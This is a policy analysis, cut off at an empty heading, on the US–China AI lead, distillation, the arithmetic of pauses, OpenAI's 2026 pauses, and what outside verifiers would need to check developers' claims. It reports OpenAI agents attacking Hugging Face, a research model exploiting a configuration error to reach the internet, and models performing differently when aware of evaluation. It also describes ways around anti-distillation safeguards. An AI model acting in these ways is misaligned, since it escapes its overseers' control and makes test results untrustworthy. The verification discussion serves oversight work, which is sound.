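A rival can stay close to the leader without doing the same research. The best-known method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which models find solutions by trial and error. A developer that distils the trained model gets many of those solutions without repeating the search. Hindustan Times reports that, in a published experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Getting close to a frontier model takes far more than 800,000 examples.

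Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba collected 151 million of them, according to 80,000 Hours. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba's campaign focused on software engineering and long tasks, the skills most useful for automated research. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and China denies extracting capabilities from American models.

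IFP has made the most explicit estimate of how much distillation narrows the lead. As ChinaTalk summarises it, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese developers, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used the limited evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments, to estimate that it shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is very close to the gap that Epoch AI observes.

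Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months, and for any compute ratio $R$

$$\text{lead in months} \approx 3.25 \times \log_2 R$$

By this formula, recovering half the lead is equivalent to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The ratio of 16 is probably the weakest input. ChinaTalk describes it as a ratio between leading developers, and 80,000 Hours as a ratio between countries. These are very different because many companies share each country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written before 2026, estimated that OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. Parrack's figures from the previous section are nine to one between the countries and 3.5 to one between a leading developer in each. The table applies the same formula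 to each ratio and subtracts an observed gap of 6.5 months.

| Compute ratio | What it compares | Lead expected from compute | Months left for copying to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Leading developers (Parrack) | 5.9 | None |
| 5 to 10 | OpenAI and DeepSeek (AI Futures Project) | 7.5 to 10.8 | 1 to 4.3 |
| 9 | Countries (Parrack) | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| 16 | IFP's estimate | 13 | 6.5 |

If Parrack's ratio between developers is right, compute alone accounts for nearly all of the observed gap, and distillation either achieves little or makes up for some other Chinese disadvantage. The figure of 3.25 months per doubling is also uncertain. It implies that effective compute, meaning chips multiplied by software efficiency, grows about 13-fold a year. If chips and efficiency each tripled annually, the 16-to-one advantage would equal a lead of 15 months. If efficiency instead grew tenfold while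 chips still tripled, as in the higher efficiency estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the lead would be about ten months.

After correcting for internal models, ChinaTalk's author thinks the true gap is nine months. If compute predicts a gap of 13 months, then copying of every kind closes only four. But he also suspects that copying closes somewhat more than 6.5 months in total. Both beliefs can be true only if compute should have produced a lead of more than 15 months, or if Chinese developers have some other disadvantage.

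Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* goes further and treats the steadiness of the Chinese lag as a sign that Chinese developers copy and release models on a regular cycle. But by the same formula, a constant compute ratio would also produce a constant lag. The lag also hasn't been very steady, with individual models ranging from 1 to 8.5 months behind.

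### Other ways to catch up

ChinaTalk prefers the word *drafting*, from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. A follower knows which methods worked and can skip the ones that failed. It can also pay less by waiting. Frontier developers pay a premium for new data sets and reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Suppliers often sell these more widely a few months later. In ChinaTalk's example, a follower that waits pays a tenth of the price for the same training.

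Ideas also spread through published papers, blog posts and conversations between researchers at parties, and people who change employers take their knowledge with them. These channels probably matter more between two companies in San Francisco than between one in San Francisco and one in Beijing. Theft is the most drastic channel, because a rival that stole the leader's trained model would close the capability gap in a day, though it would still need the chips to run it.

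American developers also learn from China's advances in efficiency. ChinaTalk argues that these advances probably don't explain how Chinese companies keep up with so few chips, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and should find more such improvements.

Copying a leader's models is more useful for catching up than for overtaking. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese press account in which he said that distilling Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the original. The Information gave another reason for the ban, that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. If followers depend this much on the leader, their speed will depend partly on the leader's releases, which affects estimates of how long a pause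 would take to erase the lead.

American developers say they have recently made distillation much harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect attempts at extraction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a drop of 90% to 99% in the data that distillers collect, and OpenAI says its own testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Hindustan Times reports that these safeguards may cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue, which suggests that the company takes the problem seriously. But Anthropic can count only the collection it detects, and it expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards.

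ChinaTalk describes several ways around the defences meant to stop followers from training on a leading model's outputs. A grey market of resellers offers access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some of them sell their customers' prompts and outputs as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically after training on those reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning is least effective for coding agents, because a customer still sees every action the agent takes, and a follower can check the resulting code by running it. Releases over the coming months will show whether the defences work, although the new limits on renting chips started at about the same time and would also widen the gap.

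### The same model on fewer chips

None of these gaps measures the capacity ratio. Kimi K3 is free to download, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more AI chips. A university with 64 such chips could run the same model as Moonshot, so it would trail Anthropic by the same number of points and months as Moonshot did with that model. But it could run far fewer research agents than Moonshot, and it would have no chips left for their experiments.

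## How long a pause would erase the lead?

In a pause, a developer might stop training new frontier models, take its AI agents off capabilities research, or only hold back its releases. Each of these leaves a different part of the lead intact.

| What stops | What continues | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier training runs | Small experiments and other research, by people and agents | The capability gap shrinks, but the leader saves up improvements for its next run |
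| AI agents' work on capabilities | Training runs and research by people | The leader slows down but keeps improving |
| Releases | All training and research | The public gap shrinks, but the true gap may not |

If a pause stops only large training runs, researchers and agents can still test ideas on small models, and the company can use whatever they find in its first run after the pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a stricter stopgap, in which companies would have to use all their compute to answer outside customers' requests. That would end training, experiments and the use of internal research agents. Companies might still generate training data for later use, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. A company could also have an outside firm produce training data with the company's models, then buy that data. AI Futures Project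 would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

A milder rule from the same proposal would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. According to the project's own modelling, this rule would slow research less than compute limits would while models are weaker, but more once they are stronger.

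### The arithmetic of a pause

Suppose the leader stops completely while its rival carries on. None of the formulas below comes from a published source. They are simple arithmetic on quantities defined earlier, as are the worked numbers. If the capability gap is $G$ points and the rival gains $r$ points a month, the lead lasts

$$t = \frac{G}{r}$$

months. A gap of ten points lasts eight months against a rival that gains 1.25 points a month.

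Estimates from real scores are similar. In late November 2026, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best Chinese score had risen by about 1.4 points a month since Kimi K3 in July, and at that pace a pause of a little over eight months would erase the gap. The average rise since DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 was about 1.1 points a month, and at that pace the pause would need to last about eleven months.

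These figures apply only if every American developer pauses at the same time. If Anthropic had stopped alone in August, its lead over OpenAI would have lasted about three weeks.

If the leader slows to a pace of $s$ points a month instead of stopping, the gap shrinks by only $r - s$ points a month and lasts

$$t = \frac{G}{r - s}$$

months. At $s = 0.5$, the ten-point gap from the first example lasts 13 months instead of eight. If $s$ is at least as large as $r$, it never closes.

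This formula applies to a leader that only takes its agents off capabilities research. Suppose it gains 1.67 points a month with a progress multiplier of 1.6, roughly what METR's figures imply for Anthropic. Without agents it would gain 1.04 points a month, and a rival gaining 1.25 would need four years to close a ten-point gap. With a multiplier of 4, the leader would fall to 0.42 points a month and the rival would close the gap in one year. Such a pause slows the leader more as AI does more of the research. The slowdown might also be larger from the start, because researchers who have come to rely on agents may work more slowly without them than they did before adopting them.

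A rival may also speed up during the pause, since its own agents improve. If its pace grows continuously at a rate $g$ per month, it gains $\frac{r}{g}(e^{gt} - 1)$ points in $t$ months. Setting this equal to $G$ gives

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gG}{r}\right)$$

If the rival's pace doubles every year, $g$ is about 0.058, and the ten-point gap lasts 6.6 months instead of eight. Acceleration matters more for a larger gap. A twenty-point gap would last 16 months at a steady pace but only 11 if the pace doubles yearly.

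The capacity ratio can run out at a different time from the capability gap. If the leader has $R$ times its rival's research capacity, and the rival's capacity doubles every $D$ months while the leader's stays the same, the two are equal after

$$t = D \log_2 R$$

months. A fourfold advantage lasts eight months if $D$ is 4. A developer whose chips and software efficiency each triple every year would double its capacity slightly faster than that. If it could get no more chips and only its efficiency tripled, its capacity would double every 7.6 months, and the leader's advantage would last 15 months.

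The formula also assumes that the leader buys no chips during the pause, but most proposals would not require it to stop buying them. If $D$ is 4 and the leader's own capacity doubles once a year, the fourfold advantage lasts 12 months.

### When the rival has less to copy

All these results depend on how fast the rival would improve while the leader is paused. Past releases are a poor guide to that rate, because they came when the rival could copy from a leader that kept improving.

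Suppose a rival starts ten points behind and gains 1.25 points a month. At that pace, it catches up in eight months. If it has learned all it can from the leader's released models by the halfway point, and its pace then falls by half, the first five points take four months and the other five take eight, so the lead lasts 12 months. If the slowdown is instead gradual, with the rival's pace halving every year, $g$ is negative and the ten points take almost 11 months. At that rate of slowing, the rival would never close a gap of more than about 22 points.

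AI Futures Project makes a similar adjustment. It puts the raw American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because so much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It does not show how it arrived at the one-year estimate.

Recent events partly test this idea. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against distillation in the autumn, so Chinese developers lost some of what they would lose in a pause. According to Reuters' sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times), these defences have slowed Z.AI (also called Zhipu) and Moonshot. Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of them. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 owed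 its performance to distillation. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week, and says a new design lets it match much larger models.

If a pause cut off access to the leader's outputs, it might slow a follower's next update within months but have little effect on a pretraining run already under way. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation feeds post-training, the later stages that refine a model for particular tasks, and so mainly affects the updates between flagship releases. The large pretraining runs behind each flagship depend more on chips.

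mtslive's *America First* argues that Chinese developers would not necessarily take the lead if American models stopped improving, because copying does little to help them overtake. They may also depend on the leader for direction. A source told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. But a company that has caught up has good models, experienced staff and its own research programme, so its past dependence is weak evidence of what it would do in the lead.

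### Fewer chips or later releases

ChinaTalk examines two ways the United States might slow down without China. The first is to limit the compute developers use for research or their use of AI to automate it. The author expects this to erase much of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous one, so giving up a large share of its chips sets a company back less than one might expect.

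We can make a rough check using IFP's estimate, from the previous section, that each doubling of the compute ratio adds 3.25 months of lead. Today's gap fits either a compute ratio of 16, if copying closes half of the resulting lead, or a ratio of 3.5, if copying makes little difference. The table shows where the lead would settle in each case if American developers used less of their compute to build better models.

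| Compute still used for development | Ratio of 16, copying closes half the gap | Ratio of 3.5, no effect from copying |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Half | 4.9 months | 2.6 months |
| One fifth | 2.7 months | Rival ahead by 1.7 months |

A cut to one fifth is plausible. AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves 5% for capabilities research, and the project assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would. For a company that now uses half its compute for development, going from 50% to the equivalent of 10% is a fivefold cut.

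Whether the American lead survives a cut of that size therefore depends on the compute ratio between leading developers, the number on which published estimates disagree most. The table may also be too optimistic, because having less compute for experiments slows software progress, and the loss grows every month the limit is in force.

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, developers keep building but hold new models back longer for safety tests. Capabilities grow as fast as before, so this isn't pacing. The author expects the true gap to persist and perhaps widen, since Chinese developers would have older models to learn from. In the author's example, copying moves China ahead by about six months, and American developers hold their models for six months longer than now. Chinese developers then lose access to about six months of new models, and the balance between the two sides hardly changes.

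The outcome depends on how much the delay slows the follower. If the public gap were seven months and Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a six-month delay would shrink that gap to one month, although American companies would have the same models internally as without the delay. If the delay slowed Chinese developers by the full six months, the public gap would stay at seven months and the true gap would grow by six. By ChinaTalk's own estimates, the true gap could grow by only four or five months, to the 13 or 14 months it would be if China could not follow the United States at all.

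Nobody knows what form pacing would take, and ChinaTalk chose these scenarios as a middle ground between what might pass politically and what might work. American companies would also lose revenue they could have spent on chips, though their Chinese competitors wouldn't necessarily gain it. And a developer can still use a model it holds back from customers to help build the next one, so delaying its release doesn't reduce the risks of automated research inside the company.

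### Getting the lead back

A developer that loses its capability lead during a pause may be able to regain it, because it keeps its chips. Parrack bases his case for pacing on this. He thinks the real American advantage over China is a lead of several years in compute, not a lead of a few months in research, so the United States can give up some of its research lead to work on safety and security.

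He estimates that a leading American developer does research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one with equally good models. After a pause, the leader would then regain 0.9 months of the rival's research each month, so it would need 6.7 months to make up for a six-month pause. The recovery time depends heavily on how much extra compute speeds up research. It would be 13 months under the lowest exponent considered earlier and three and a half months under the highest.

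Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average, although the American lead should have grown by almost 11 months a year if faster research translated directly into a longer lead. This is presumably because Chinese developers copy American work, or because new ideas become harder to find at the frontier. After a pause, the lead would therefore probably return to about its old size and stay there.

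The leader may also resume with more chips than it had when it stopped. If its stock triples each year, a six-month pause leaves it with 1.7 times as many. The extra chips help it recover but also make resuming more dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that compute that builds up unused under an international agreement could cause very fast progress once the agreement breaks down.

Parrack thinks pacing would cause a smaller net loss of lead than such sums suggest, for two reasons. First, developers who rush have accidents. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little or no time. Second, American companies are not on course to secure their models against theft by a state. If they used the pause to improve security, their lead would be smaller but they might keep more of it.

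He adds that even with no lead in model quality, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, in the economy or in defence. He also considers the objections that China might pool its compute when the United States can't, that export controls might fail, and that the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling compute would weaken his estimates the most. In 2025, AI Futures Project imagined China putting two thirds of its compute into one national project. That project would have a tenth of the world's compute, and the largest American company would have 15% to 20%. The company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the project, and its research would be only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. It would need between 14 months and more than two years to make up for a six-month pause.

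The United States could respond by pooling its own, much larger stock of chips, but companies that compete for customers and investors would have to agree to this or be forced to do it. China has shown little sign of pooling so far. In that scenario, China would have begun pooling in 2026, but in late November The Business Times reported that Moonshot was looking for its own chips to rent in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers by itself.

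A failure of export controls would probably erode the lead more slowly. AI Futures Project thought that weak enforcement would leave the United States with a slight lead in 2027 that shrank to almost nothing by 2030, and that strong enforcement could preserve a solid lead until 2035 or later. Weak enforcement is a much smaller risk for a pause of a few months than for a policy of permanent pacing. Anthropic is more worried, and has published a scenario for 2028 in which the United States leaves loopholes in the controls open and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls on its competitors.

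Since November 19, stricter controls have required data centres outside China to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot relies heavily on such rentals. If it loses all of them, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. One person with knowledge of the company expected its next flagship model, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027.

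It is still unclear how strict the rule will be in practice. VOA reports that some existing providers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain permission, and that the Commerce Department will decide case by case. Other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips, and Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group calls 2027 "a critical year" for whether domestic chips can sustain long training runs.

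The usual answer to the risk of losing the lead by accident is that the United States can speed up again if China gets too close, as AI Futures Project suggests. This works only if the leading developer resumes early enough to train and test a better model before its rival catches up. If that takes three months, a developer whose lead would last eight months has to resume after five. It also has to notice in time that the rival is catching up. Public scores would give some warning as long as Chinese developers release their models quickly, but not if a national project kept its best model secret.

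### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped part of its frontier work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. These partial pauses are the closest thing to a real test of how long a pause would have to last to erase the lead.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company first suspended frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly soon. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, it also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. As of that date, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many tasks involving its next flagship, Astra. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according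 to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The large run restarted on August 28, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. The safeguards delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but a two-week pause does not stop a company from finishing a model that is mostly done.

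The September pause was shorter and broader. It followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* says that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. The pause therefore began on September 20. (NDTV dates the incident to September 2, probably a misprint.) Because internal use also stopped, the pause must have interrupted at least some of the research that agents do.

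OpenAI kept releasing models while frontier training was stopped, launching GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. An outsider could not have detected the pause from the release dates alone.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI then dropped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in late November Claude Fable 5.2 was alone in first place on the index, with OpenAI behind it. But in OpenAI's own results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points more than Claude Fable 5.2 at a twentieth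 of the cost, according to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

OpenAI slipped from joint first on one index, but the pauses may not have been the reason. First place changes hands often, and Anthropic was not running at full speed either. Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that both companies had held models back or were still doing so in August. Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra may have mattered more than the pauses, because it left OpenAI without a new flagship for two and a half months.

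The expected effect was also too small to detect. The two pauses in reinforcement learning add up to 25 days. Even if all progress had stopped for that long, OpenAI would have gained only about 1.4 fewer points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the recent pace of 20 points a year. The 90% range around a single model's score extends about three points in each direction.

The safeguards that remain after the pauses may slow research more than the pauses themselves. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model activity it watches, so the same chips can support roughly 17% fewer monitored agents. Frontier training now also takes place without internet access, in offline environments that OpenAI describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

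OpenAI published that description on October 23, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart as news the same day. By then OpenAI had been training again for 22 days, twice as long as the pause. A rival that had paused in solidarity and waited for a public announcement before resuming would have lost three weeks to OpenAI.

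## What would a verifier need to see inside the leading developer?

OpenAI could train for three weeks in October without outsiders noticing because all the evidence was in its own records. Most of the evidence for a lead in automated research is also in the developer's own records. Nobody can check the claim "we are six months ahead" in one step, but a verifier (anyone outside the company whose job is to confirm its claims) could check narrower claims about four things: how good the company's internal models are, how much of its compute goes to research, how much work its AI agents do, and how fast its models improve as a result.

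Developers already keep some of the relevant records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions internal tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey as unpublished evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. But the company selects what outsiders see. Its reports run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report need not be complete. A verifier who sees only the records a company has chosen can check whether they are accurate but can't tell what is missing.

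### Five records and how to check them

To check the first of the four claims, a verifier would need two records, because a lead depends on both when the company got its models and how good they are. The verifier would need a ledger for the second claim, logs for the third, and project files for the fourth.

| Question | Record | How a developer could falsify it | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good are the internal models? | The verifier's own tests on unreleased models | Hand over a weaker version than staff use, or train a model on the test questions | Match the tested model to the one in daily use, and keep the questions secret |
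| When did the company get them? | Register of training runs | Leave out a run or misdate it | Look for the run's chips in the compute ledger |
| How much compute goes to research? | Ledger of compute by use | Book research as customer service | Customer bills, chip purchases and electricity use |
| How much work do agents do? | Logs of agent activity | Run agents on pointless tasks, or leave some agents out | Trace a random sample of tasks to the code and experiments they produced |
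| How fast do models improve as a result? | Project records | Compare with a weak starting point, or credit AI with gains from other sources | Retrain small models with old and new methods, and interview staff in private |

A test score depends on which version of a model the verifier gets. A developer that wanted to look less capable could supply a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, while its researchers used the finished model. To detect this, the verifier has to calculate a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code derived from a model's file, for both the tested model and the one on the researchers' platform. If the fingerprints differ, the developer supplied a different model. The verifier also has to give the model the same tools and thinking time that researchers give it.

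A model may also do worse on a test without its developer causing it to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of being evaluated affected their behaviour. So the verifier should also check the model's performance on real assignments, where it has less reason to think it is being tested.

The register of training runs would show how long the developer delayed releasing its models, which public time gaps leave out. METR's work at Anthropic produced part of such a register. The Indian Express reports that METR dated three recent models and identified an unreleased one from 2022. METR knew the models by codenames that Anthropic had shared, and understood that the company used different names internally. The codenames are enough to chart scores against dates, but someone looking for missing runs would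 need the internal names to match the register with other records and with what staff say.

The compute ledger is the most useful of the five because its entries must sum to the total chip-hours available. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its ledger lists 45 million for customers, 18 million for training and experiments, 6 million for research agents, and 3 million as idle. If Alder had secretly used 10,000 chips for a training run all month, it would have to hide 7.2 million chip-hours under one of the other headings.

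Serving customers is the largest category, so it is the easiest one to hide other work in, but customers have their own records. If Alder billed them for 240 trillion tokens that month, and the verifier finds that one chip produces 8 million tokens an hour, serving them took about 30 million chip-hours, not the 45 million Alder reported. Some of the other 15 million may be spare capacity for busy hours, so the difference doesn't prove that Alder lied, but the verifier would know to investigate those hours.

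A verifier would also need to check the total number of chips. If the developer rents them, the cloud company will have invoices, but if it owns its data centres, outsiders hold fewer records, mainly of chip purchases and electricity use. Electricity use can reveal a hall full of undeclared chips, but it can't show whether chips are being used for research or for serving customers.

The verifier should draw its own random sample of agent logs, including failed and abandoned tasks. If AI led 26 of 100 sampled tasks, the true share would probably be between 17% and 35%. With 400 tasks and the same share, the range would narrow to 22% to 30%. If tracing each task to its results takes an hour, 400 tasks would take one person ten weeks. The sample would improve on Anthropic's index, in which the company's own models made the ratings.

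Project records are the hardest to interpret. The verifier can measure progress by having the developer train two small models, one with last year's methods and one with this year's. If the new methods reach the same score with a third of the compute, software efficiency has tripled, at least at that size. The test doesn't show whether the gain came from AI. To find out, the verifier needs dated proposals, results and decisions, which would indicate where each idea came from and how long people spent on it. Staff can say whether these records give a fair picture, but they may speak less freely with a manager in the room. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

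### Reasons to overstate a lead and to understate it

A company that looks well ahead attracts investors, customers and recruits. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, the largest listing in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But if a lead brings a duty to slow down, the company has a reason to understate it. Anthropic has a similar reason to understate the speed of its automated research, because its policy attaches consequences to a doubling of the pace.

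A company can give a slanted account without falsifying anything. Anthropic's August risk report may be an example. The public version said that AI had not yet made the company's research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

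The public sentence was a defensible summary of that evidence. "About two" would have been defensible too, and METR thought it would have told readers more. The episode illustrates that when an estimate is that close to a threshold, a bias of a few per cent is enough to change which side it is reported on, and that an outsider can detect such a bias only by reading the private version. It does not prove that Anthropic chose its words to stay under the threshold.

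A company has reason to give investors a high figure and regulators a low one, and misleading investors carries legal penalties. So the verifier should ask for everything the company has told either audience about automated research and require the company to explain any differences. Some differences will be innocent, because the documents cover different months or define "twice as fast" differently.

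In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. His example is Anthropic, which wrote a framework to comply with California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He reads this as one submission for the law and a different one "for real". A regulator who checks only the legal document may be checking the less important one, though having two documents isn't evidence of deceit.

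### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed so far

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on September 12, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By early December both companies had started, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

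A verifier doesn't need any of the excluded material to check a lead. To check Alder's ledger, it needs only the total number of tokens billed, not the customers' messages. Without the architecture, it can't calculate how many tokens a chip should produce in an hour, but it can run the model and count them.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. Reuters describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the highest tier. The tier matters to anyone reading the results, because a favourable report from the lowest tier was published with Anthropic's approval.

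OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, covering agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. METR will study OpenAI's monitoring and misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. All four assignments concern safety, and none includes measuring how much research OpenAI's agents do or how fast its models improve.

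The pilot's access is also much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but reaches the same conclusion about access. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

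Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, so its work should continue until about March 2027. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An evaluator under these terms could hear from ten researchers that agents now choose most experiments, yet be able to publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

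METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving is still the only one that bears directly on a lead. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that the assessment began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. With its access, METR could count unreleased models and rule out training compute as the cause of the faster pace, but redactions hid much of the evidence on how much AI contributed. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which a reader would need to judge whether the faster pace will last. In some places, METR found it hard even to describe what was missing without revealing it.

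### Amodei's proposals of November 30

Amodei's second essay on pacing outlines a federal law in five principles. Three would require companies to open their records directly, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail. Companies would have to report serious incidents and assess alignment, monitoring and security when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using one internally, and before they release one. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Every frontier company would also have to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, modeled on bank supervision.

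The other two principles would be impossible to enforce without such records. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time a company could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, although it could use the model for safety work. To check this, a verifier would need agent logs that identify the model behind each task, and would need to sample the tasks the company labelled as safety research. The verifier would also need the register of training runs, because a company could declare a model finished, keep training it under another name during the waiting period, and then use the improved version on the first permitted day.

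The last principle sets safety standards that rise with capability. Amodei prefers a capability threshold to a cap on compute. Models that passed the threshold without matching improvements in safety would be blocked. He proposes no specific values for the threshold and would leave them to an agency. A verifier could check a compute cap mainly from the ledger, but for a capability threshold it has to test internal models, and if the rule is to stop a training run, it has to test them before they are finished. OpenAI proposed perplexity as a yardstick the week before, and it has the advantage that developers can measure it during training.

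Anthropic has begun applying parts of this to itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, on top of the dozens who have already moved, and testing the 14-day wait described in the first section. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

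An evaluator inside the company could confirm all three from a register, a staff list and agent logs. The delay is the easiest to check, since a frontier pretraining run accounts for much of the ledger. It is harder to establish how much the delay slows the company, because smaller-scale research continues and, as UA.News reports, will make up for some of the lost time. If the company used the six weeks to run hundreds of small experiments on better training methods, the January run could start from a stronger position than the November one would have.

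### What the law requires

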